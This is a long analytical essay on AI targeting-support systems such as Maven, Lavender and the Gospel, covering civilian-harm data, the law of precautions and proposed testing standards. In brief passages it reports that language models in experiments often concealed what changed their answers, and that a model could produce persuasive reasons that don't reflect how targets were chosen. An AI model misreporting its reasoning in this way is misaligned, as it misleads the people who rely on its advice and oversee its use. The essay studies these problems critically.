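Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. It uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes and the lowest credible number of civilians killed in each. The figures below come from that comparison.

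| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

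The difference between the two rates in the last row could easily be chance, because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. A rough 95 percent range for the change runs from a fall of four percentage points to a rise of 17.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show that Maven caused it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without any AI.

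Maven could still have contributed by helping to find more targets faster, which was one of its purposes. A study that only compared deaths per strike would miss this effect. To separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon classifies which strikes used it. The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible". Its analysis does make it harder to claim that early AI targeting protected civilians, since none of the figures support that claim.

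#### A vehicle that people had missed

One strike from this period shows more clearly how a commander might use a detection. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, as Shabibi recounts from Manson's book.

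A survivor named Barakat told National Public Radio (NPR) that he was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it, which a model that recognises vehicles cannot determine. A commander who understood that a detection gives no information about a driver's intentions would have had to look for other evidence, such as whether the vehicle was approaching the raid or only travelling down the road. He may well have known this and fired anyway. With his troops on the ground 300 metres away, he might have had only moments to decide.

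After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It is unclear from the admission whether the software misidentified something or correctly identified a target that al-Rawi was near.

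### The benefits and the missing overrides

The most credible benefit is speed. People on several sides of the argument agree that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes, and Israel's use of the Gospel also suggests that these systems save time. Speed can protect soldiers, for instance by letting them hit a missile launcher before it fires.

There is much less evidence that the systems protect civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and Israel's military has said that the Gospel allows precise attacks with little harm to people who are not involved. Neither has published figures that would let anyone check these claims. Still, it is plausible that some uses protect civilians. For example, a program that compared every entry with a public map might have saved the children in Minab, and the changes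 to Maven are an attempt to build something similar.

The public record also contains almost no information about successful overrides. Reporters learn about strikes that killed civilians because there are bodies, wreckage and relatives who talk. When an analyst recognises that a proposed target is a school and deletes the recommendation, outsiders have nothing to notice. There may have been hundreds of such cases in Iran or Gaza, or very few, so the known failures can't be used to calculate how often human review works.

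Kochavi said that Israel attacked half of the Gospel's 100 daily targets in 2021, but analysts did not necessarily reject the other half. The army may have lacked the aircraft to attack them, or the fighting may have ended first.

The manual check of Lavender's list is the closest thing to an override record that anyone has described. Staff compared several hundred of the system's answers with their own judgement and disagreed with about one in ten. According to Abraham's sources, commanders took that result as a reason to stop requiring the comparison.

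## How much must a commander understand before acting on a recommendation?

Whether a commander may stop checking a system with a 90 percent record is partly a legal question. No treaty sets how much she must understand before acting on a machine's recommendation. The law regulates what she must do before an attack, and those duties determine how much she must understand.

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its general rule on precautions as customary law. Lawyers widely regard the other rules below as customary too.

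### The duties before an attack

Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, this duty applies throughout planning and execution, not only when someone approves a strike.

Under Article 57(2), the people who plan or approve an attack must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the conditions, time and resources, so planners with a month must do more than a missile crew with a minute. It also depends on rank, because a targeting officer can look up a building on a public map, but only a senior commander can postpone a campaign until new satellite images arrive. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, quotes commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend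 up the chain of command to the highest levels.

Under Article 52(3), if it is unclear whether the enemy is using a school or another normally civilian place for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it is not. Kumar notes that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has recognised a similar duty since 2023. Software can interfere with this rule, because an officer who sees a building clearly labelled "barracks" has no reason to doubt its use, and without doubt the presumption does not apply.

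The proportionality rule requires the commander to weigh the expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage, and a decision-support system may supply either forecast.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers assess these decisions by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this as a trained and competent commander acting in good faith, under similar conditions, on the information available at the time. A strike that kills civilians can therefore be lawful if a reasonable commander would have approved it, and a reckless strike can be unlawful even if the target building turns out to be empty.

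Under the standard, avoidable ignorance does not excuse a commander. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that the test is whether she knew, or should have known, about the risk. Suppose a database entry on a building is nine years old. If the date was on her screen, it counts against her even if she didn't read it. It also counts if she could have learned it by calling an analyst and had time to call. If the building had changed but the only evidence was inside it, that probably doesn't count against her.

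The standard therefore covers her understanding of the software indirectly. A court could ask whether a competent commander would have known that the program doesn't check how old its entries are. The answer would depend on her training, the manual, and what other officers at her level knew.

It also makes quick verdicts difficult. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law cannot provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. One likely reason is that outsiders can see the damage on the first day but may wait years for records of what the commander saw.

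### The argument from opacity

Several writers think that these duties limit how far a commander may rely on software she can't see into. Their points combine into an argument with four steps:

1. The commander must judge for herself whether the attack is lawful.
2. To judge, she needs grounds that she can examine.
3. An opaque recommendation, meaning one whose basis nobody can trace, gives her no such grounds.
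4. It therefore cannot carry the decision, and she must find other grounds or hold fire.

Dorsey supports the first step by stressing that the law requires a fresh assessment of proportionality in each case and that people remain responsible for it. She also cites Zhou and Greipl, who wrote on the ICRC's law and policy blog that a DSS can usefully inform decisions the law requires but should never replace human judgement.

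In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) make the strongest statement about opacity. They point out that many rules of IHL assume people can foresee what their weapons will do. If nobody can foresee a system's behaviour or explain it afterwards, its users can't meet some of these obligations. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that fully opaque AI, with no interpretability at all, is inconsistent with states' legal obligations, though in their abstract they write more cautiously that using it "could violate international law".

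Kwik and Van Engers write mainly about robots and set aside purely digital systems that support tactical decisions. But an officer who receives advice from such a system can look for other evidence before acting. An opaque recommendation to look at a certain building is harmless if she then inspects it properly. Kwik and Van Engers's conclusion therefore applies to a decision-support system only when the officer has no other evidence, or no time to consider any.

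In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine reports of Israel's systems in Gaza. They argue that such software can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions, and that people are wrong to assume it only assists human decisions.

### Could a number replace the commander's judgement?

Militaries already use numbers to settle some decisions about strikes. The United States and some allies have used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a ceiling on expected civilian deaths. If the estimate for a strike is below the ceiling, an officer may be able to approve it without asking a superior. A program that estimated casualties and compared them with the ceiling could do most of this work without the officer.

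Dorsey objects that a fixed threshold can't replace proportionality, which is a qualitative judgement about a particular case. Suppose the ceiling is ten deaths and the program estimates nine. Nine would be excessive if the target were an empty lorry, but twelve might not be if it were a missile about to hit a city. The estimate also depends on assumptions, such as whether it is a working day or a holiday. A commander who sees only the number can't tell whether those assumptions are right for the day of the strike.

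Her objection still allows for calculation. A commander can hardly forecast the effect of a bomb on a block of flats without an estimate of the blast, and software may produce a better estimate than the commander's staff. The ceiling can also be useful as a rule about who must approve a strike. It becomes a problem when officers treat a number below the ceiling as proof that the strike is lawful.

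Another reply is that human judgement is unreliable too. William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, accepts in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that people make mistakes, probably more of them as war speeds up, but he thinks that others can identify, understand and learn from these mistakes. With AI, it may be impossible to find out what went wrong soon enough, or at all.

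Human errors can also be hard to explain. Investigators never satisfactorily explained why a crewman on the Vincennes reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Engineers can at least rerun a program, if someone has kept the data and the same version of the software. The better reason to keep a human judge is that the law places the duty on people, and an army can question, retrain or prosecute a person who neglects it.

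The first step of the argument therefore holds, with the qualification that the commander doesn't have to establish every fact herself. She must decide whether the expected harm is excessive and whether her staff have checked enough. The duty to verify falls on everyone who plans or approves the attack.

### Commanders already trust sources they cannot inspect

A commander acts on the judgment of analysts whose thoughts she can't inspect, reports from informants she has never met, and radar she couldn't repair. If "grounds that she can examine" meant the inner workings of a source, she would have to discard most of the intelligence she receives.

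The usual answer is that staff can be questioned. A commander can ask her analyst how old the image is, who else has seen it and what would change his mind. He may volunteer a doubt she hadn't thought of, and he knows he may have to answer for a careless report. A handler can likewise describe an informant's motives and past reports, and look for a second source.

This answer doesn't work as well for sensors, since nobody can question a radar. But a radar measures something, such as altitude, and engineers know from physics when the measurement is likely to be wrong. A program that labels a building "command post" draws a conclusion from many pieces of evidence, much as an analyst does, so a commander has more reason to ask how it reached that conclusion.

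A language model can answer a commander's questions, but in the experiments with planted hints, models often failed to mention what had changed their answers. People, including analysts, also give mistaken accounts of their own reasons. Questioning an analyst helps mainly because his answers lead to evidence that someone else can check, such as a dated photograph. If a program supplies the same photograph, the commander can examine that evidence even though the network that chose it remains opaque.

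The second step of the argument is therefore right only if modified. A commander needs some evidence about this particular target, apart from the recommendation, that she or her staff can examine, but she does not need to follow the reasoning of every source.

### When is a tested record enough?

An opaque recommendation can give the commander some grounds for acting, contrary to the third step of the argument. If a program has been right about 98 of every 100 buildings in similar conditions, its answer is evidence the commander should consider, even if nobody can explain it.

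Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, uses this kind of reasoning to argue against the demand for explanations. He begins with autonomous weapons that have been in service for decades, most of which, including anti-radiation missiles, contain no AI to explain. A soldier who fires one needs to know when it will and won't work, but not how to build or repair it. Wood argues that the simpler AI in most current military systems is easy enough to explain, so the problem arises only for truly opaque systems.

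For those, he thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate why it misbehaved. Its users need to predict its behaviour and respond to it, which they learn by working with it, as handlers do with combat animals. He also worries that calling a system "explainable" could make users think it leaves less room for mistakes.

The experiments described earlier give this worry some support, but the danger seems to depend on the kind of explanation, since one-sided arguments misled people more than quoted evidence did.

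Wood's position is closer to Dorsey's than it first appears. He expects a person who supervises a system to understand its capabilities, its limits and the situation well enough to judge whether the system is reliable and halt it if necessary, though he rejects the idea that users need a full explanation of its behaviour. An officer reviewing a long list of targets would find that requirement hard to meet.

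His argument also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that armies act in good faith and set their systems conservatively, missing some real targets to avoid false ones. In a 2024 report that Dorsey quotes, the ICRC warned that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would spread death and destruction faster and more widely. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender's developers had included civil defence workers among their examples of Hamas operatives. A commander who knows only how often a system was right may therefore not know whom its developers counted as a correct target.

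Boothby also warns that a system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce a disastrous one. For example, the detector that relied on tyre tracks had a genuine record of success, but that record no longer applied on paved roads.

A program's record of accuracy may also not satisfy the law on its own. Article 57 requires staff to do everything feasible to verify a target and sets no level of accuracy at which verification is complete, so whether they can rely on the record alone depends on what other checks they could have made. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 buildings and is right about 98 percent of them, which leaves 20 errors. If a quick comparison with recent images would catch 18 of them, staff who have time for the comparison must do it. A crew with one minute to stop an incoming missile may have nothing better than the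 record, and for them it may be enough.

By this reasoning, the 90 percent result for Lavender was a poor legal ground for dropping individual review of targets. Staff had just shown that they could do such reviews, which found errors in about one case in ten. The army could argue that it had too few people to review tens of thousands of names this way. It would then have to explain why it couldn't have struck fewer people or waited, at least when the target posed no immediate threat.

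### Can a commander assume that her government has vetted the system?

Boothby argues that commanders can have confidence in the weapons issued to them, because states are supposed to acquire only weapons that comply with the law that binds them. He extends this reasoning to decision support, so a commander whose unit receives an AI system may assume that she can lawfully use it "within the constraints identified in the concept of use document".

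This is sensible as a division of labour. A captain can't test the guidance of every missile, and an army would achieve little if each officer had to repeat the work of its laboratories. It also puts responsibility for a bad system on the people who approved it, who had the time and data to find its faults.

However, even if vetting establishes that a commander can use a program to find buildings, it doesn't establish that a particular building on her target list is a barracks. Boothby himself points out that a system can perform exactly as its designers intended and still do a task incorrectly. The duty to verify a target applies to each attack, so laboratory testing can't fulfil it in advance.

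The commander also has to know the assumption's limits. If she reads in the document that testers used images of desert, she can't rely on the assumption in a city. Boothby says that a change in the intended circumstances of use requires further legal advice, but a commander can ask for that advice only if she notices the change. He also wants testers to find out whether the system reliably notifies its operator when it isn't working as designed. Without that result, she doesn't know whether the absence of a warning means that the system is working as designed.

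Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, but it is unclear how far this duty extends to programs that only advise, so some of the software may never have been reviewed. Boothby expects states to decide that trustworthiness is a matter of degree, and thinks they may need to set thresholds for different uses. Until they do, a commander who assumes that her government has vetted the system is relying on an unwritten standard.

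The argument from opacity therefore supports a narrower duty than its four steps imply. A commander may act on an opaque recommendation if the system has a good record in similar conditions and her staff have made the other feasible checks. To know whether both are true, she must understand what the system checks, what it leaves to people, and whether the present case is within the limits of its testing.

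### What lawyers have concluded about Minab

Checking the target at Minab would have been easy and might have saved the school. The Just Security analysis notes that the site was fixed and observable, and that commercial satellite images showed its civilian use. It describes the use of years-old data as hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible", and treats the failure to verify as a breach of Article 57 separate from the attack on a civilian building. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, thinks any reasonable commander would have required regularly updated satellite images. She adds that the strike took place on a Saturday, a school day in Iran.

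Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. He said the agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and that analysts routinely warned their superiors that they were falling behind. He also said staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that the leadership found this acceptable. If he is right, the agency knew many of its records were out of date, even if the officer who approved the strike did not.

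A lawyer in the targeting cell might not have caught the error. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the agency's outdated label would have missed it. The label described a lawful target, and the lawyer would have needed a reason to question it.

Lawyers disagree more about whether the strike was a war crime, which depends on what those responsible were thinking. Just Security's *Expert Guidance* explains that a reckless attacker consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk to civilians, while a negligent one should have known the probable result. A state may be legally responsible when its forces kill negligently, but the individual is not criminally liable.

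*When Intelligence Fails* concludes that the strike was probably not a war crime, because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and the paper found no sign that anyone in the targeting chain knew the building was a school. Kumar replies that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated a reckless attack on civilians as a wilful one. US military law generally requires intention, and the Pentagon's manual says that poor military judgement is not by itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. More than 100 international law experts in the United States took a middle position in April 2026, writing that the strike probably violated international humanitarian law and could be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged.

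In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least accepted the risk.

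The firmest conclusion came in September from a UN fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission can't bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

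An analyst reportedly noticed the changes at the school in 2019, and commanders reportedly bypassed general warnings about old intelligence in 2026. Together, these reports suggest that the US military had the information it needed. But a criminal court would have to prove what a particular person knew, and no public evidence shows that anyone who approved the strike had seen the 2019 note. The bypassed warnings still matter because *When Intelligence Fails* doubted that commanders could be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them. A warning that many entries are out of date is less specific than a warning about one building, but it makes it harder for commanders to claim they didn't know.

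### Does relying on software excuse the mistake?

Misunderstanding an AI system could protect an individual officer from a war-crimes charge that a better-informed colleague would face. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. An officer who sincerely believed this did not consciously disregard the risk that the intelligence was outdated, because she thought the software had checked for it. Her mistake would look negligent instead of reckless.

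A commander's false belief about what Maven checks would not excuse the state. The duty to verify remains with people, and the reasonable commander standard includes what she should have known about her tools. But if the army never told its officers what Maven left unchecked, much of the blame moves up to those who fielded the system and trained the officers.

Bo thinks that using AI could make the breach worse. She writes that planners choose which datasets such platforms use, and that the platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that if Maven received outdated data, the failure to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Bloomberg later reported that Maven did not flag the entry for Minab and gained new functions for reassessing intelligence only after the strike. This complicates Bo's argument, which applies directly if a suitable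 warning existed and nobody switched it on. If the warning didn't exist yet, the fault lay in assuming that the data was being checked when it wasn't.

Woodcock and Dorsey are more concerned that using the software could lower the standard by which courts judge its use. If armies get used to approving hundreds of targets a day, a few seconds of review may come to look like all that is feasible, and more civilian deaths may pass as reasonable mistakes.

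Courts could resist this by asking who set the pace. A missile crew can't choose when the enemy fires, but the planners of the Iran campaign knew when it would start and how many targets they had put on the list. Delay would have had military disadvantages, especially on the first day, when surprise is most valuable, and the law lets commanders take those into account. But to weigh them properly, commanders had to know what they were giving up by not waiting, including how many of the targets nobody had checked for years.

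*When Intelligence Fails* suggests a lesser charge than a war crime. Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a service member commits an offence by negligently failing to perform a duty that he knew or should have known about. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school, but they would have to tie the failure to a specific person. That would be difficult because many people had reviewed the entry over the years. The code also would not cover civilian analysts.

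## What should a requirement of understandability and predictability contain?

An officer can't neglect a duty to understand her software unless someone has defined that duty. A standard of "appropriate" or "sufficient" understanding is too vague, because almost anyone could claim to meet it. Lawyers, researchers and legislators have proposed more specific standards. An army could require the system to give reasons for every recommendation, or require users to know how it performed in tests. The army could also limit where people use the system and for which tasks, spread the necessary understanding across many people, or keep the software out of some decisions. Most advocates want a combination of these measures.

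### Reasons for every recommendation

The ICRC comes closest to asking for reasons. In April 2025 it published 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems in an annex to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. Under one of them, developers should design the interface so that users can challenge an output and understand how the inputs led to it, how much weight each dataset had, and how current the data are. The interface should also avoid overwhelming users, which is hard to do while showing them all this information.

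Read strictly, this would exclude most neural networks. A post on the ICRC's own law and policy blog argues that people cannot properly understand how these systems reach their decisions because of the black-box problem. If that is right, no supplier could fully comply. A supplier could still appear to comply by having a language model write a paragraph of reasons for each target. Such a paragraph may not reflect how the system chose the target, and a persuasive one can lead people to accept wrong advice.

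The part about data is much easier to meet. Software can list the records it used for a recommendation and the date someone last confirmed each one. The officer can then see which facts to check, although she still won't know why a building ranks fourth instead of ninth.

### Tested performance and known limits

Wood and others would rather have users learn when a system works than why it gave a particular answer. An army that adopted this standard would have to test the system in conditions like those it would face in war and tell users the results. The ICRC wants these tests to include enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour. It also wants developers to retest the system whenever the software or its intended use changes, and to tell users if it was tested only in simulations.

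Some American legislators would also compare a system's performance with that of people. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews bills that US senators introduced in May and June. One of them, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would let the defense secretary waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing a similar job.

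The same benchmark would not be enough for a DSS, because an error rate doesn't reflect how many targets are proposed. Suppose analysts working by hand propose 50 targets a day and get 5 percent wrong, which is two or three errors a day. A program that proposes 1,000 a day and gets 4 percent wrong would meet the benchmark but make 40 errors a day. The benchmark would also need a rule on how many recommendations the reviewers can handle.

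Testers also have to decide what counts as success. Just Security points out that the bills leave open whether testing should establish a system's technical performance, military effectiveness, legal compliance or effect on civilians. For example, a program that is excellent at finding launchers could still often fail to detect the families living beside them.

A bigger weakness is that test results go out of date. Once fighting starts, each side tries to do what the other doesn't expect, and the ICRC warns that training data can then quickly lose their value. Even an officer who knows the system's record perfectly may not know how well it currently performs.

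### Limits on where, when and for what

Commanders need to know less if the requirement sets limits on a system's use, because they have to know those limits but not how the system works. CSET recommends that commanders authorise a DSS for a particular time, place and context, and that they be able to reverse the decision when conditions change. It compares this with the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which has a setting that lets it fire by itself. Crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure. The ICRC similarly wants armed forces to use a DSS only for tasks and contexts in which they have rigorously tested and reviewed it.

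Software can enforce some limits, for instance by rejecting images from a region that the tests didn't cover. Language models are harder to confine because a user can type any request, so CSET calls for both written guidelines and technical guardrails for them.

Limits that suit one war may not suit another. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war against an opponent like China, where the pace and scale would be very different. Deptula was discussing the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm, but his argument applies equally to limits on software.

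Checking every target may be more feasible than the number of targets suggests. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). If a rule required a fresh 15-minute check of each one, the checks would take about 3,250 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day could finish in about 41 days, roughly the length of the campaign, which lasted about 40. The main difficulty is the first day, when so many of the strikes come at once, but staff can do much of that checking before the war begins.

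### Understanding spread across many people

No single person needs to know everything about a system if the right people know their own parts. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, takes this view in *Responsible by Design* (2025). It describes responsibility as distributed, joint or shared among the people involved throughout a system's life. It also wants developers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the start, and institutions to train people to make informed decisions.

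The designer would know what the training data left out, and the tester would know the conditions in which the system failed. Lawyers would know which uses they had approved, analysts would know the district, and the commander would know what to ask each of them. In CSET's example of why this division matters, a language model that summarises reports may be safe with a trained intelligence officer but not with a senior commander who lacks the background to notice an invented fact or a missing warning.

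CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A general who has seen a system make errors in testing, such as mistaking a bus for a launcher, probably understands it better than one who has only read the manual.

Armies already divide knowledge this way for aircraft and radar, but each person may wrongly assume that someone else has checked. One American analyst reportedly knew in 2019 that the building in Minab had changed, but the information went no further. This standard therefore needs written handovers and one person who answers for the result. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, which Just Security also reviews, would name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. GC REAIM is less precise, because it leaves ultimate responsibility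 for critical decisions with "human operators", which could be read to mean an analyst with no authority over the strike.

### Keeping the software out of some decisions

For a few decisions, many people think no standard of understandability and predictability would be high enough. GC REAIM wants a legally binding commitment that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The ICRC would keep decision-support systems out of nuclear command and control and stop them from feeding targets directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention. These proposals are much narrower than a complete ban on AI in targeting.

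Speed is another reason for exclusion. It came up at a hearing on 16 September 2026 held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives. The commission's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a software supplier. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

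That concern supports a narrower rule than a complete ban, under which an army could use the software only as fast as people can review its output. In the earlier example, each of the ten teams spent 14.4 minutes on a recommendation, so together they could handle about 42 an hour. At that pace, the thousand decisions an hour that US Army leaders want would take 240 teams. The ICRC's version of this idea is "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. None of the Senate bills limits the pace of operations, and Just Security notes that the US military tends to resist such limits.

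However, if the software is banned, a commander under missile attack still has to choose what to do, and she may have less information and more work.

### The case against heavy requirements

Every check takes time, and people can die during the delay. Suppose staff spend ten extra minutes checking each of 100 suspected mobile missile launchers. They find that two are civilian lorries, each with five people nearby, so the checks save ten lives. But during the delays, four real launchers fire and each salvo kills three people, for a total of 12 deaths. The same checks on 100 warehouses would cause almost no harm, because a warehouse will still be there in ten minutes.

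People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In the Air Force's planning experiment, the best program produced valid plans far more often than people did. People wrote the false entry for the school in Minab and failed to correct it. A requirement so demanding that commanders stop using the software might therefore increase civilian deaths. The ICRC accepts that careful use of these systems could reduce civilian harm, for example by warning forces that civilians are present or by recognising the emblems that mark protected sites.

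Adversaries may not accept the same limits, and an army that needs an hour for a decision its enemy makes in five minutes may lose the people it is trying to protect. CSET quotes Australian defence scientists who expect adversaries that adopt such technology to have "a dramatically reduced decision-making cycle", and it lists Chinese and Russian plans for AI in command.

These are good arguments against long checks before urgent strikes, but weaker ones against preparation. Testing officers in advance, or having the software show the date of each database entry, gives an enemy no advantage. Speed also doesn't help if the target is wrong, because the missile has been used and the real launcher is still in the field. A sensible requirement would consist mostly of preparation before the fighting, and would then call for more checking of a fixed building than of a launcher about to fire.

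### Five things an army could check

The vague words in existing policies are more useful when turned into tests that a person can fail. The middle column below lists requirements from published proposals. None of these proposals sets a pass mark, so the tests in the last column are illustrations with invented numbers.

| Question | What published proposals ask for | Illustrative test |
|---|---|---|
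| Can the user say beforehand when the system is likely to fail? | Training in its limits and weaknesses (ICRC); exams for people involved in lethal operations (CSET) | Sort 20 cases into those the system's testing covered and those it didn't, with at least 15 right |
| Can the user name what the system does not check? | A record of the limits of testing, available to users (ICRC) | Answer ten questions about what the software checks, with no mistakes |
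| Can the user see the age and source of the data? | An interface that shows how current the data are (ICRC) | Find the date and source of the oldest fact behind a recommendation within 15 seconds |
| Does the team catch planted errors? | Tests of how people work with the system (Schiff's bill, in Just Security) and of automation bias (ICRC) | Show a catch rate above 80 percent while rejecting at most 5 percent of sound recommendations |
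| Can someone stop the action in time? | The ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force (Senate defence bill, in Just Security) | Halt 19 of 20 surprise drills before the simulated strike |

If half of the 20 cases in the first test fall outside the system's limits, someone who guesses has about a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more right. The second test allows no wrong answers because a single false belief about the system can lead to a bad decision. Some staff at Central Command could probably have answered nine questions about Maven correctly and still wrongly believed that it flagged old intelligence.

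Planting errors is the most informative test and the hardest to run well. The limit on wrong rejections is necessary because a team could catch every error by rejecting everything. A small test also leaves the team's true catch rate uncertain. A team that catches 18 of 20 errors scores 90 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 68 percent. For testers to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above 80 percent, the team would need to catch 14 of 14 errors, or 21 of 22.

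If 2 percent of recommendations contain errors, as in the earlier example, testers would need 700 recommendations to include 14 errors, and one team would take 168 hours to review them. If testers instead plant an error in one of every ten recommendations, the team needs to review only 140, which takes about 34 hours. But people who meet an error every two or three hours stay more alert than people who meet one every 12 hours, so the shorter test would overstate how well the team catches errors. Testers could partly correct for this by slipping a few errors into ordinary exercises without warning.

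The last test depends on the sum of several delays. Suppose an aircraft will release its bomb in 12 minutes. An officer takes three minutes to notice a problem and five to check it. She needs two more to reach someone with the authority to stop the strike, and the order takes one minute to reach the pilot. The total is 11 minutes, which leaves one to spare. But if 11 minutes is the average, many drills will take longer than 12, so an army should measure how often it stops the strike in time rather than the average delay.

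Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require uncertain or unusual outputs to go to a person for additional review, according to Just Security. Testers could also check whether the software flags such outputs by giving it images of snow or unfamiliar camouflage and counting how many it passes on without a warning.

### One recommendation under five standards

A hypothetical case shows how the standards differ. A program recommends a strike on a warehouse at the edge of a town. A nine-year-old entry in the army's database lists the warehouse as an ammunition store. Yesterday's satellite image shows lorries at the door, and this morning a listening post picked up military radio traffic nearby. The program combines the three facts, scores the target at 91 percent and ranks it 140th on a list of 300.

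The building has held no ammunition for four years, and a relief agency now stores flour there. The lorries are delivering food, and the radio belongs to a checkpoint down the road. The strikes begin in six hours. Four teams are reviewing the list, and a proper review takes 15 minutes.

| Standard | What it would do here | Would it stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for every recommendation | The program truthfully cites the entry, the lorries and the radio traffic | Not by itself |
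| Tested performance and limits | The officer learns that the program recognises lorries well and never checks old entries | Only if she then looks up the warehouse |
| Limits on use | A rule blocks fixed targets whose use nobody has confirmed in the past year | Yes |
| Understanding spread across people | An analyst who covers the district knows about the relief agency | Only if she sees the list, or her knowledge reaches the commander |
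| Exclusion when review can't keep up | The teams can review 96 targets properly, so the other 204 wait | It would postpone it |

The reasons are accurate but still mislead, because two recent facts make the old one look confirmed. Lorries outside a building suggest military activity if it is an ammunition store, but not if it is a food depot. A date next to the entry would help, as in the barracks example. But if all four teams have to get through the whole list, they have less than five minutes for each target, and an officer who notices the date may well move on without checking whether the entry is still correct.

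The rule about old entries works because it doesn't depend on anybody becoming suspicious. If the army had instead restricted the program to regions and types of target that its tests covered, the restriction would have failed because the warehouse met both conditions.

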